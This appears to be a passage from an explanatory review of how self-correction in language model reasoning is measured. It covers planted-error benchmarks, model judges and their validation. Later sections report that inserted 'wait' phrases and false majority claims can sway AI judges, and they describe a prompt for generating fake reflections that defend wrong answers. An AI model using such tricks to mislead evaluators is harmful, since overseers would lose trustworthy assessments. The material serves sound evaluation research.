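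Question difficulty also confounds the lift, since hard questions can lead to both corrections and wrong answers. To control for this, Nyandwi and colleagues had Qwen3-4B answer each of 250 mathematics questions eight times and compared traces for the same question. In the reasoning version, traces with a self-correction were 26.7 points more accurate than traces without one, compared with 16.5 points for all the text reasoning models together. Difficulty may have hidden some of the association in the combined figure, but the models and questions also differ.

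Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correcting an error. Two attempts at the same question can contain different errors or none, and errors may be easier to fix when the model is already using a good approach. A fairer test would compare traces that contain the same error, which the experimenter can insert.

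## Tests with planted errors

To test self-correction with a planted error, the experimenter writes the start of the model's answer, including a known mistake, and lets the model continue as if the text were its own. For 17 × 24, the planted text might be "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 58, so the total is 398." The experimenter already knows that 58 is wrong and that the answer should be 408, so the main question is whether the continuation recovers from the error. In a natural trace, a researcher has to find the error first, and even careful readers disagree about where the errors are. The experimenter can also give many models the same planted text, so differences in recovery can't come from one model having made easier mistakes.

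The method only works if the experimenter can write the opening of the model's turn. Most providers of closed models don't allow this, so nearly all the results below come from open models.

### The same error from the user and from the model

A model that leaves a mistake uncorrected may not know better, or it may know better and not use the knowledge. To separate these explanations, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical wrong text in two places. In one condition, the text was in the model's own turn and the model continued it. In the other, it was in the user's message and the model replied. Tsui calls the gap between the two the self-correction blind spot:

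Blind spot = 1 − P(right answer | error in model's turn) / P(right answer | error in user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when the error is in the user's turn and 20% when it is in the model's own turn, its blind spot is 75%. A blind spot of zero means the model does equally well in both conditions, and a negative value means it does better with errors in its own turn. Tsui sets the blind spot to zero if the model never recovers from the user's errors.

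The benchmark has three datasets. SCLI5 ("Self-Correct Like I am 5") contains wrong answers to trivial questions, such as 1 + 1 = 3. GSM8K-SC contains solutions to grade-school word problems. GPT-4.1 put one mistake into each solution, and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked that the mistake led to a wrong answer. PRM800K-SC contains model-written solutions to harder problems, with the models' own errors. The table shows the average share of right answers for 14 models without built-in reasoning.

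| Dataset | Items | Error in user's message | Error in model's turn | Model's turn, "Wait" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 286 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 1,313 | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 448 | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5%, and 62.8% on tests of logic and object tracking. For Claude Sonnet 4, one of two closed models that Tsui could test, it was 41.4%. Models differed widely. On SCLI5, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, with their thinking mode off, corrected 0.4%.

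Reasoning models had small or negative blind spots. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs recovered from 91.6% of the GSM8K-SC errors in its own turn and 88.9% of those in the user's message. But the 8-billion-parameter version still had a blind spot of 49% on SCLI5.

Tsui attributes the difference to training data. In four common datasets for training ordinary chat models, the median example contains no marker. In OpenThoughts3, a dataset written by a reasoning model, the median example contains 170. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from another reasoning dataset reduced its blind spot by 76.0%.

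Because the blind spot is a ratio, it can also shrink when a model gets worse at handling the user's errors. On SCLI5, the newly trained Llama's accuracy on user errors fell from 79.7% to 67.8%. Its blind spot was 8.8%, but would have been about 22% if that accuracy had stayed the same. The training still greatly improved accuracy on errors in the model's own turn, from 13.6% to 61.9%.

The two conditions also differ in where the error appears in the conversation. "The answer is 3." is a complete reply, so a model that finds it in its own turn can stop there, whereas a model that reads it in a user's message has to respond. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of this position from that of the speaker's role. Some of the blind spot may be a tendency to stop after a finished answer.

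### Four verdicts instead of one

Tsui used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. For errors in the model's turn, the judge received the question, the right answer, the planted text and the continuation. It judged, yes or no, whether the final answer was right, whether the reasoning was right, whether the model backtracked and whether the model admitted the mistake. The invented continuations below all follow "17 × 4 = 58, so the total is 398."

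| Continuation | Right answer | Right reasoning | Backtracks | Admits mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I made a mistake. 17 × 4 = 68, so 408." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Let me use 17 × 25 = 425. Then 425 − 17 = 408." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "I made a mistake. 17 × 4 = 78, so 418." | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| "I made a mistake. I'll add 10, so 408." | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The four verdicts let a researcher count repairs, failed repairs and lucky answers separately. A judge that checked only the answer would treat three of these responses as equally successful, although one starts again without mentioning the error and another reaches 408 by luck. The wrong answer, 418, would pass if the judge looked only for an admission of error.

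Models sometimes reach the right answer by luck. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* gives an example in which a model has to work out how much water is in a mixture of two drinks after someone spills a litre of one. The model's earlier solution gave 14.67 litres. After "Wait," was added, the model objected that this wasn't a whole number and rounded it up to 15. The right answer is 15, but the way to get it is to add the 6 and 9 litres of water in the remaining drinks. The study marks the output as correct.

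Tsui's judge prompt doesn't define backtracking, so the judge decides whether a change of method counts. Tsui measures the blind spot using only the verdict on the answer. Gemini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all agreed on 95.0% of 238 samples, but Tsui doesn't report agreement on the answer and on backtracking separately. Judges can agree more easily on whether an answer is 408 than on whether a model backtracked.

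Researchers can also plant errors to test the judge. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) took 720 solutions with correct answers and made four damaged copies of each. One kind of damage changes only the final answer, while another deletes the last quarter of the reasoning and leaves the answer correct. If a judge meant to check reasoning mostly looks at the answer, it should catch the first kind and miss the second.

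### Altered solutions during pretraining

Essential AI planted errors to find out whether models can correct mistakes before any reinforcement learning. For *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, its researchers tested 40 versions of the open OLMo-2 models, saved at different points in pretraining. They used six datasets covering mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge.

For the grade-school problems, DeepSeek-V3 turned each correct solution into a short Python program, introduced an error and turned the program back into prose. There were seven kinds of alteration:

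- changing a starting value
- changing the first calculation
- changing the last calculation
- adding a needless step near the start
- adding a needless step at the end
- leaving out the first calculation
- leaving out the last step

Applying all seven alterations to 1,319 problems produced 9,233 altered solutions. The researchers discarded 163 in which the final answer hadn't changed, leaving 9,070. Some alterations test correction better than others. If the alteration removes the last step, a model can reach the right answer by continuing the solution, without rejecting any earlier claim.

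In 231 of the 240 combinations of model version and dataset, the model recovered from at least one planted error. This standard is easy to meet, but accuracy also rose with training. On a cleaned-up version of the grade-school problems, the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of training compute was 0.84.

The researchers also gave the models their own wrong solutions. The models then recovered at least once in 154 of the 240 combinations, and the correlation on the same problems fell to 0.32. These questions were harder because the researchers kept only those that every tested version of a given size had got wrong. Even so, steady improvement on planted errors is weak evidence of steady improvement on a model's own errors.

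To check the classifier for explicit reflection, 24 people labelled 360 outputs, 120 from each of three benchmarks. Two people labelled each output independently. The researchers then reviewed the labels, resolved disagreements and applied their own definition consistently. Between 95% and 100% of the outputs that the classifier flagged contained explicit reflection, depending on the benchmark. The classifier's main weakness was therefore missed reflections, and the researchers accept that it will undercount them.

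These figures may be somewhat inflated. Essential AI used the final labels to both calibrate and evaluate the classifier, and doesn't report how often the two annotators agreed before the review. If they often disagreed, the classifier's high precision would show that it follows the researchers' definition, but not that other readers would apply the definition the same way.

### Altering the opening of a solution

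*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests errors planted much earlier in the solution. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens, and Llama 3.1 405B then made a small change, such as turning "60% of $5" into "60% more than $5". The original model continued from the altered opening. In a separate test, every model continued altered openings that Llama 3.1 405B had written. The table shows results for five of the seven models on grade-school problems.

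| Model | No planted error | Own opening, altered | Llama's opening, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

R1 lost little accuracy in either test. Some of the ordinary models also recovered fairly often, sometimes by explicitly correcting the error and sometimes without mentioning it. Silver and colleagues conclude that models without special reasoning training are better able to correct themselves than earlier studies suggested. They told their grader to ignore errors in the reasoning and check only the final answer, so lucky answers and fresh starts count as recoveries in the table.

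These recovery rates also depend heavily on the test. In Tsui's test on the same family of problems, Qwen 2.5 72B recovered from 58.0% of the errors in its own turn and Llama 3.3 70B from 27.5%. In the test by Silver and colleagues, Llama did slightly better than Qwen. The errors, their positions and the prompts all differed between the two tests, so a recovery rate from one test shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of the model.

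### Are planted errors like real ones?

Planted errors can be unnaturally easy to spot. Silver and colleagues say theirs may be, because a different model introduced them and most were low-level changes to numbers or operations. A more realistic error would be a wrong choice that the tested model itself considered likely.

One example in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* asks which object in a row is furthest from a paperclip. The planted solution first gives the teal cup as the answer, then includes a warning that someone might mistakenly choose the pink textbook because of its bright colour, and ends with the textbook as its final answer. The model rejected the textbook but repeated the solution's earlier error by answering "teal cup", although the green bracelet is further away.

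Tsui makes a more direct comparison. When the error was in the user's message, Qwen2.5-7B reached the right answer on 89.5% of GSM8K-SC and 57.6% of PRM800K-SC. Tsui then collected 172 errors that the same model had made and left uncorrected in mathematics problems, and presented them as the user's. The model reached the right answer in only 6.4% of these cases, or 12.5% when the two hardest sources of problems were left out.

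Part of the gap is due to selection, because a model's uncorrected errors tend to occur on problems it finds hard. Across the models and sources Tsui tested, models fixed between 4.3% and 10.8% of their own errors in this way. Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model knew enough to catch, and cautions that the 64.5% blind spot does not estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use.

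Reasoning models also perform less uniformly on natural errors. Nyandwi and colleagues measured how often a trace with at least one detected failure still ended in a right answer. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, 40.8% of such traces did so for reasoning models and 17.8% for ordinary ones. On the logic benchmark LogiQA2, the order was reversed, with 11.1% for reasoning models and 24.5% for ordinary ones, which errors planted in arithmetic would not have revealed.

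A model may also behave differently because the inserted text is unlike its own. QwQ's accuracy fell from 66.4% to 24.0% when it continued Llama's openings, and Silver and colleagues observed that it often failed to start its usual self-checking after text in an unfamiliar style. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reduces this problem by altering a model's own reasoning at fixed points and having the model continue, so that only the altered passage may be unlike the model's own writing.

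*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites earlier research which found that success doesn't simply rise or fall with how deeply an error is embedded in the reasoning. A test that always plants the error in the opening could miss this, so it is useful to test errors at several points.

The hardest problem is that a model can solve the question again without using the planted text. This matters for the blind spot too, because a model that replies to a user's wrong solution with a fresh one gets credit for handling the error even if it never detected it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests for this by hiding the question, so that the model has only the damaged reasoning. If the model still reaches the right answer, it can't have solved the original question afresh. A failure is harder to interpret, because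 some errors can't be detected without the question. A model could repair "17 × 4 = 58" from the planted text alone, but if that text used 17 × 42 where the question had 17 × 24, nothing in it would reveal the mistake.

### "Wait" as a cause and as evidence

Adding "Wait" after the planted error reduced the average blind spot in Tsui's test by 89.3%, from 64.5% to about 7%, with no further training of the models. With "Wait" added, DeepSeek-V3 was right in 90.2% of cases, almost the same as DeepSeek-R1 without it (90.8%). Since each model continued the same text with and without the word, the improvement must come from adding it.

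It is less clear why "Wait" helps. It keeps the model from stopping at the wrong answer and also suggests that something is wrong. "But" and "However" do both as well, yet they raised accuracy on GSM8K-SC only to about 61%, compared with 79.6% for "Wait", so the choice of word matters. Testing a neutral word such as "Also" would help show how much of the improvement comes from simply making the model continue.

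Every item in the benchmark starts with an error, so the test can't show how often "Wait" makes a model abandon a right answer. Half of the SCLI5 items are also questions about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, so a model that rejects the planted answer has only the correct one left. A fairer test of the intervention would include the same questions with right answers planted.

Essential AI compared three endings to the altered solutions: no added words, "Wait," and "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy with "Wait," fell between the other two and closely followed this formula:

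Accuracy with "Wait," = e × A + (1 − e) × B

In the formula, e is the share of outputs with explicit reflection after "Wait,", A is the accuracy after "Wait, I made a mistake", and B is the accuracy of outputs without explicit reflection when nothing was added. If e is 40%, A is 60% and B is 10%, the formula gives 30%. "Wait," therefore seems to help when it leads the model to discuss the error, and to do little otherwise.

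The researchers conclude from this that explicit reflection and accuracy are causally connected. The experiment does show that adding "Wait," improves accuracy, but the researchers didn't control which outputs then contained explicit reflection. Obvious errors may be easier both to mention and to fix, which could explain why explicit reflection and accuracy are correlated.

These experiments don't show that a "Wait" the model writes itself is good evidence of a correction. In the experiments, an error always comes just before the word, but in ordinary traces most "waits" follow correct steps.

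Models can also recover without writing "Wait". After a planted error in GSM8K-SC, QwQ-32B began with "Wait," 72.5% of the time, but DeepSeek-R1 most often began with "But", and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode most often began with "The". A keyword search must also exclude the experimenter's text. One of Essential AI's planted solutions contains "Wait, I forgot to count the couch" before the model takes over.

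*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) found that inserting expressions of uncertainty steered four open models away from wrong reasoning paths, but that the models were poor at monitoring their own reasoning as they wrote. Even when the location of the error was known, they solved fewer than 40% of the problems.

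## How a model-based judge is designed

In a planted-error test, the experimenter knows what the mistake is. A judge reading an ordinary trace has to find the mistake, then decide whether the reasoning model replaced it and whether the replacement is right. How well it does this depends partly on the judge model and partly on the evaluator's instructions.

### Who decides, and by what criterion

An evaluator chooses whether a program or a model judges self-correction and, separately, whether that judgment depends on wording or on changed content.

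| | Wording | Changed content |
|---|---|---|
| **Program** | Searches for "wait" | Compares 398 with 408 |
| **Model** | Looks for phrases that suggest a restart | Looks for a claim that the text replaces |

A method for judging self-correction can use a program or a model, and it can examine wording or content. These two choices are easy to confuse because keyword rules usually use a program to check wording, while model-based judges usually assess content. Other combinations also exist. Kang and colleagues compared each answer in a trace with the next, using a model to extract the answers and a program to compare them.

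A model prompted to look for restart phrases is still judging wording. It will recognise "hang on a moment" even if that phrase isn't on a list, so it should miss fewer phrases than a keyword rule. But it will also accept trace (b), "Wait, let me check. Yes, 408", which corrects nothing. If a paper reports only that it used GPT-4o to detect self-correction, readers therefore can't tell what it measured without seeing the prompt.

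### What goes into the prompt

If the judge is asked only "Does the model correct itself?", it may be inconsistent across traces about whether a harmful revision or a change of method counts. Stating the conditions for a self-correction removes most of this ambiguity. Exclusions can then remove predictable false positives, such as confirmatory checks, suppositions that the model tests and drops, and errors quoted from the problem. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also excluded changes of notation, hedges such as "maybe", and methods that the model names without rejecting an earlier attempt.

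The judge needs the question and enough of the trace to see both claims, which is difficult when traces are long. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro cut each trace to 4,096 characters before sending it to the judge. This probably lost little, because their mathematics prompt limited outputs to 750 tokens. But 4,096 characters of English is about 1,000 tokens, and Qwen3-8B averaged more than ten times that on AIME 2024 before its first candidate answer. The same cut would remove about nine-tenths of that text.

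Splitting a trace into windows keeps all of the text, but if the trace gives 58 in one window and corrects it to 68 in the next, neither window shows the correction. Overlapping windows help when the two claims are close together, but the judge may report the same correction twice, and each extra window adds another chance of a false positive. For claims that are far apart, the evaluator can have a model list the claims in the whole trace and then judge only the pairs that conflict.

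Supplying the reference answer helps the judge tell a correction from a harmful revision. However, if the reference shows that the final answer is right, the judge may be more likely to label a change in the reasoning as a repair. Similarly, GPT-4o's labels for confidence may have reflected correctness in the study by Nyandwi and colleagues. An evaluator can reduce this risk by asking about the revision in one call, without the reference answer, and about correctness in another. The reference usually covers only the final answer, so the judge still has to work out intermediate results, such as 17 × 4 = 68.

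Requiring the judge to quote both the rejected claim and its replacement guards against verdicts based on tone. In (b), there is no replacement to quote. A program can check that both quotes occur in the trace in the right order, and use their positions to remove duplicates from overlapping windows.

The judge should quote the claims, not just the text near a marker. The judge used by d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro returned up to 120 characters before the first marker and up to 140 characters starting from it. If the first "wait" begins a harmless check and a later one begins the correction, those excerpts show the wrong passage.

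Separate fields for revision and correctness prevent a harmful revision from counting as a success, as Tsui's four verdicts did for planted errors. For an ordinary trace, the fields can follow the conditions in the definition:

| Field | Trace (a) | Trace (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected claim | "17 × 4 = 58, total 398" | "340 + 68 = 408" |
| Replacement | "17 × 4 = 68, so 408" | "17 × 4 = 58, so 398" |
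| Was the rejected claim false? | Yes | No |
| Is the replacement true? | Yes | No |
| Does the answer use it? | Yes | Yes |

A program can then compute the label from the fields. Anyone who prefers a different definition can recalculate the rate without rerunning the judge, which isn't possible if the judge returns only "yes" or "no".

The evaluator also has to decide how to count "unsure" verdicts. Counting them as "no" lowers the false positive rate but discards some real corrections. Suppose a judge returns 60 "yes", 40 "unsure" and 900 "no" verdicts. The self-correction rate is 6% if the unsure verdicts count as "no" and 10% if they count as "yes". Publishing all three totals lets readers see how much this choice affects the rate.

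### Requiring both a cue and a revision

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro made several of these choices in order to keep false positives low. They wanted to know whether a model's accuracy improves when it changes its reasoning strategy partway through a trace. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on three tasks: cryptic crossword clues, mathematics problems and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded board to free a car. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on mathematics. Every 50 training steps, they had the current version of each model attempt every test question eight times at each of four temperatures.

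A trace counted as containing a shift only if it had both an explicit cue and a "material revision". A revision was material if the model rejected or corrected an earlier idea, chose a new candidate answer, changed its method or resolved a contradiction. The detector had three stages:

1. A program searched the trace for cues from 13 groups of phrases, including "wait", "I was wrong", "turns out" and "doesn't fit". A trace with no cue received the label "no shift".
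2. GPT-4o read each remaining trace, along with the cues that the program had found, and decided whether a material revision had occurred.
3. If GPT-4o's verdict was uncertain or unreadable, the label was again "no shift".

The table shows the results for the 1,043,200 traces from the three trained models.

| Model and task | Traces | Shift detected | Right without a shift | Right with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
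| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 83,200 | 1.22% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 320,000 | 2.65% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 320,000 | 14.32% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 160,000 | 1.50% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 160,000 | 5.04% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

The overall rate of 6.31% depends heavily on Rush Hour, which accounts for about 70% of the detected shifts. The mix of tasks also distorts the paper's main comparison of accuracy. Across all three tasks, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right in 2.57% of traces with a shift and 16.44% of those without. But more than 80% of its shifts occurred in Rush Hour, which it almost never solved. Even if shifts were unrelated to accuracy within each task, this mix would produce figures of about 5% and 16%. In crosswords, traces with a shift were right more often than those without.

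The mathematics results are better evidence that shifts are associated with wrong answers, because the gap appears in all three models. Part of this gap comes from the difficulty of the questions. When the researchers controlled for the problem and the temperature, the gap for Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 18 points to about eight. The same analysis found no clear difference in crosswords. The remaining gap in mathematics doesn't show that shifts do harm, because a model often changes course after it has already gone wrong.

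The researchers also defined a stricter "aha moment", which applies to a question and a particular version of the model rather than to a single trace. Earlier versions must have nearly always failed the question and rarely shifted while attempting it. In the current version, traces with a shift must be right more often than traces overall. Only 1.79% of samples met this definition. It's a reasonable test for sudden insight but not for counting ordinary self-corrections, because a model that routinely fixes its own slips would fail the condition that earlier versions rarely shifted.

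Prompting the model to reconsider gave different results from waiting for it to shift by itself. The researchers reran each question with the sentence "Wait, we need to reconsider" and an instruction to think step by step. Math accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 50,574 answers changing from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. On smaller samples, accuracy rose by 6.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B but fell by 4.2 points for Llama 3.1-8B.

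### What the cue requirement gains and loses

This detector requires a trace to pass both stages, which reduces false positives but also lowers sensitivity, as in the detector that Liu and colleagues built from a keyword rule and a judge. If 80% of corrections come with a cue and the judge recognises 90% of those, this detector finds 72% of all corrections.

The judge sees only traces that contain a listed cue, so a better judge can't raise sensitivity above the share of corrections that contain one. Trace (c) never reaches the judge. "17 × 4 is 68; the 58 above should be 68" openly admits an error, but it apparently doesn't reach the judge either, because it contains none of the listed cues.

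The researchers tested for this problem by having people read 100 mathematics traces without cues, and none contained a qualifying shift. But 100 traces are too few to rule out a low rate of missed shifts. If the true rate were 3%, a sample of that size would contain no shifts about 5% of the time. The detector found shifts in 2.65% of this model's mathematics traces, so missed shifts could be as common as detected ones. The test is also weaker if the readers applied the full definition, which requires a cue, because they would have had to reject any shift in these traces.

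The judge's instructions may have lowered the count further. GPT-4o's main prompt included an instruction to be conservative because "these events are rare", although the study was meant to measure how rare they are. Five versions of the prompt gave the same label 98% to 99% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was lower, between 0.66 and 0.77, because nearly every label was "no shift". All five versions required a cue and a revision, so their agreement doesn't show how many shifts the judge would find under a different definition.

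GPT-4o's labels matched the majority vote of human readers on 18 of 20 traces, a kappa of 0.79. The human readers agreed less with each other, with an average kappa of 0.42 between pairs. They also had stricter instructions. They had to answer "no" if the model only fixed some arithmetic, whereas GPT-4o's prompt accepted the correction of an earlier idea. A human reader would therefore reject trace (a), while GPT-4o would probably accept it. Even without that mismatch, 20 traces would be too few to show how GPT-4o handles different kinds of correction.

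A trace from the human survey illustrates the difference between a shift and a self-correction. The question gives the greatest common divisor of two numbers as 210 and their least common multiple as 210³, and asks how many values the smaller number can have. The model first concluded that both numbers were 210, but one had to be smaller, so it tried other combinations. It finally claimed that there were infinitely many values. GPT-4o reported a shift, which is reasonable because the model changed its approach. But the right answer is 8, and the model never corrected its omission of 7 as a prime factor of 210.

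The researchers also compared the judge with the cue search alone on traces that Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote at a temperature of 0.7. In mathematics, the cue search flagged 1.20% of traces and the judge 0.30%, which suggests that three-quarters of the traces with a cue contained no material revision. Accuracy was lower in the flagged traces, by 4 points for the cue search and 14 points for the judge. However, the main analysis reports shifts in 2.17% of mathematics traces from the same model at the same temperature. The two sets of figures can't describe the same traces, because the judge only reviews traces that the cue search has flagged, and 2.17% is more than the 1.20% flagged here.

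### Three detectors on the four traces

The table shows how each detector judges the four 17 × 24 traces when it follows its rule exactly. The keyword rule searches for "wait". The cue-and-revision judge requires a cue and a material revision. The content-only judge ignores wording and requires the text to replace a false claim with a true one.

| Trace | Real self-correction? | Keyword rule | Cue-and-revision judge | Content-only judge |
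|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Replaces 58 with 68 after "Wait" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (b) Checks 408 and keeps it | No | Yes | No | No |
| (c) Replaces 58 with 68 silently | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| (d) Changes 408 to 398 after "Wait" | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The cue-and-revision judge counts two self-corrections in the four traces. That total is correct, but only because wrongly accepting (d) offsets missing (c). Adding a field for correctness would exclude (d). Catching (c) would require dropping the cue search and sending every trace to the judge.

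The content-only judge gets all four right because these traces are one line long and the arithmetic is easy. In a trace of 10,000 tokens, it would have to find two conflicting claims with no marker to show where to look, and know which one was true. An evaluator who drops the cue requirement should therefore expect the judge to find more implicit corrections, but can't assume it will find most of them.

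### Detecting a correction, then classifying its trigger

*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* uses two prompts in sequence so that the judge, GPT-5, doesn't have to detect and explain a correction in the same step. The first prompt gives the judge the question, the solution and the correct answer, and tells it to accept only corrections that lead to a right answer. The judge must also describe the wrong path and quote the phrase in which the solver recognises the error.

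The second prompt classifies the trigger of each correction. A trigger is "evidence-based" if the solver found a clear sign of error, such as an impossible value or a contradiction, before deciding to make the correction. It is "suspicion-based" if the solver re-examined the work without any such sign. If the solver computed 17 × 24 as 399 and then wrote that a multiple of 24 must be even, the trigger would be evidence-based. The trigger in (a) would be suspicion-based, because nothing before "Wait" shows that 58 is wrong.

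The researchers ran these prompts on eight attempts at each of 600 mathematics problems. Six models without special reasoning training made 10 to 44 corrections each, nearly all triggered by evidence. Four reasoning models made 622 to 755 each, and suspicion triggered 22% to 35% of them. The researchers conclude that the ability to doubt a step without visible evidence helps reasoning models recover from hidden errors.

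The researchers ran the first prompt only on solutions with correct answers, so the counts are too low. In the earlier invented example of 200 traces, searching only those with correct answers would find 30 of the 40 corrected errors, giving a rate of 15% instead of 20%. This method also can't show whether corrections help, because every correction it finds is in a solution with a correct answer.

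Comparing the number of corrections between models can also mislead, because a more accurate model has more solutions to search. Qwen2.5-7B answered 2,232 of its 4,800 attempts correctly, and the judge found 11 corrections in those solutions, a rate of 0.5%. Qwen3-14B-Base answered 3,399 correctly, and the judge found 25 corrections, a rate of 0.7%. The second model has more than twice as many corrections, but the rates are closer. This effect is far too small to explain the difference between ordinary and reasoning models.

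In a separate test, the researchers examined whether unprompted doubts were justified. They took 80 outputs from each of the four reasoning models, cut each one at an expression of doubt, and had GPT-5 judge whether the model had been on a wrong path just before the doubt. GPT-5 judged that it had in only 24.4% of cases on average, ranging from 15.8% for Qwen3-14B to 37.3% for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

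The paper describes this figure as the precision of suspicion-based corrections, but under the first prompt, a correction counts only if the earlier path was wrong, so precision should be 100% by definition. The sample seems to cover expressions of doubt in general, most of which would be confirmatory checks or harmful revisions. The researchers argue that even these imprecise doubts are useful, because an error that produces no contradiction would otherwise go unnoticed. The doubts may help the model, but an evaluator still can't count each one as a correction.

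### When the wording sways the judge

A judge with a sound definition may still respond to the tone of a trace. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) had models choose between two answers to a question. DeepSeek models tended to favour the second. On one dataset of human preferences, DeepSeek-V3 chose the better answer 93% of the time when it came second and 39% when it came first. The researchers suspected that the models treated the earlier text as reasoning and the later text as a conclusion.

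Wang and colleagues inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers that the DeepSeek judges were comparing. The phrase contains no information about either answer, yet it moved the judges further towards the second. They call this "superficial reflection bias".

They didn't test judges of self-correction, but a similar bias would matter there because a replacement always comes after the claim it replaces. A judge that favors the later claim, especially after a "wait", would tend to accept (d) as a correction. The risk is probably lower where the judge can check the claim independently. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, moving the right answer to the first or last position left 99% of DeepSeek-R1's choices unchanged.

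False statements in the text can also mislead a judge. When Wang and colleagues inserted a claim that most people favoured the wrong answer, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 73% to 37% on the same preference dataset and from 92% to 82% in mathematics. A trace can contain a similar claim about itself, such as "I have now fixed the error". This kind of claim needs a separate test, since it may sway a judge more or less than a claim about majority opinion does.

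Warning the judge helps with some biases. A prompt that warned it not to be swayed by popular opinion and other known influences raised average accuracy from 47% to 66% on one preference dataset with false majority claims. On chemistry questions with the same kind of claim, the prompt lowered accuracy from 50% to 48%. In the tests of position bias, this prompt, worked examples and a general instruction to check for bias each changed average accuracy by no more than five percentage points. Wang and colleagues tested these remedies on four kinds of bias but not on the inserted "wait".

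A judge that reasons before it answers may also help. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that such judges appeared better able to disregard superficial features like length and order. Wang and colleagues similarly found that reasoning models were often more resistant than ordinary ones on factual questions, but the reasoning models still changed many verdicts, so an evaluator can't assume that one will ignore the wording of a trace.

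*Towards Evaluting Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (2025) includes a prompt that could help test a judge for this weakness. The prompt instructs a model to write a flawed reflection that begins with a possibly correct intuition, includes an explicit phrase of reconsideration and ends by defending a wrong answer. When the intuition is correct, the reflection has the same structure as (d). A judge that labels these reflections as self-corrections either relies on the language of reconsideration or can't tell which answer is right.

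Pairs of traces that differ only in wording can distinguish between those explanations. Removing "Wait" from (a) shouldn't change the verdict of a content-only judge, because the text still replaces 58 with 68. Adding "Wait, I made a mistake" before a correct restatement of 408 shouldn't turn a "no" into a "yes". If the verdicts do change, the judge is relying on wording even though its prompt tells it to judge content.

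## Validating a judge and correcting its counts

Pairs of traces that differ only in wording can expose a judge that relies on tone, but they don't show how often it errs on real outputs. To find that out, people have to label some of the same outputs. A full validation has five steps:

1. Draw some outputs that the judge flagged and some that it didn't, separately for each model and type of text.
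2. Have at least two people label them without seeing the judge's verdicts.
3. Calculate how far the judge and the people agree beyond chance, and estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity.
4. Run the judge on a negative control, a set of outputs that should contain no self-corrections.
5. Use the estimated error rates to correct the judge's count.

### A judge that scores each attempt

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used two judges in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, one of which failed its check against a human. They studied self-correction under activation steering, which adds a fixed signal to a model's internal activations as it writes, to push the text towards a chosen topic. They asked models 38 everyday questions, such as how to add two fractions or organise a closet, while steering the answers towards unrelated topics.

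In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked about probability while being steered towards body positions throughout its response. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and went on to explain probability.

The main judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each response into attempts and scored each attempt from 0 to 100 on how well it answered the question and avoided the steering topic. The prompt allowed the judge to mark a new attempt only where the model explicitly started over. In the probability example, the first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75 because a stray reference to optics remained.

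Under this design, Llama-3.3-70B made more than one attempt in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses. The last attempt scored higher than the first in 3.8% of all responses, or about half of those with more than one attempt. A harmful revision like (d) would count toward the first rate but not the second.

McKenzie and colleagues trained the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on examples that go off topic, admit it and start again. The model restarted more often when the training data contained more of these examples, but the share of restarts that helped stayed flat. Judged by the count of restarts alone, self-correction would have seemed to improve steadily. The researchers caution that they tried only one training recipe and didn't steer the model during training.

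Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic had a similar effect. Attempts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% and recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%, but the share of restarts that helped hardly changed.

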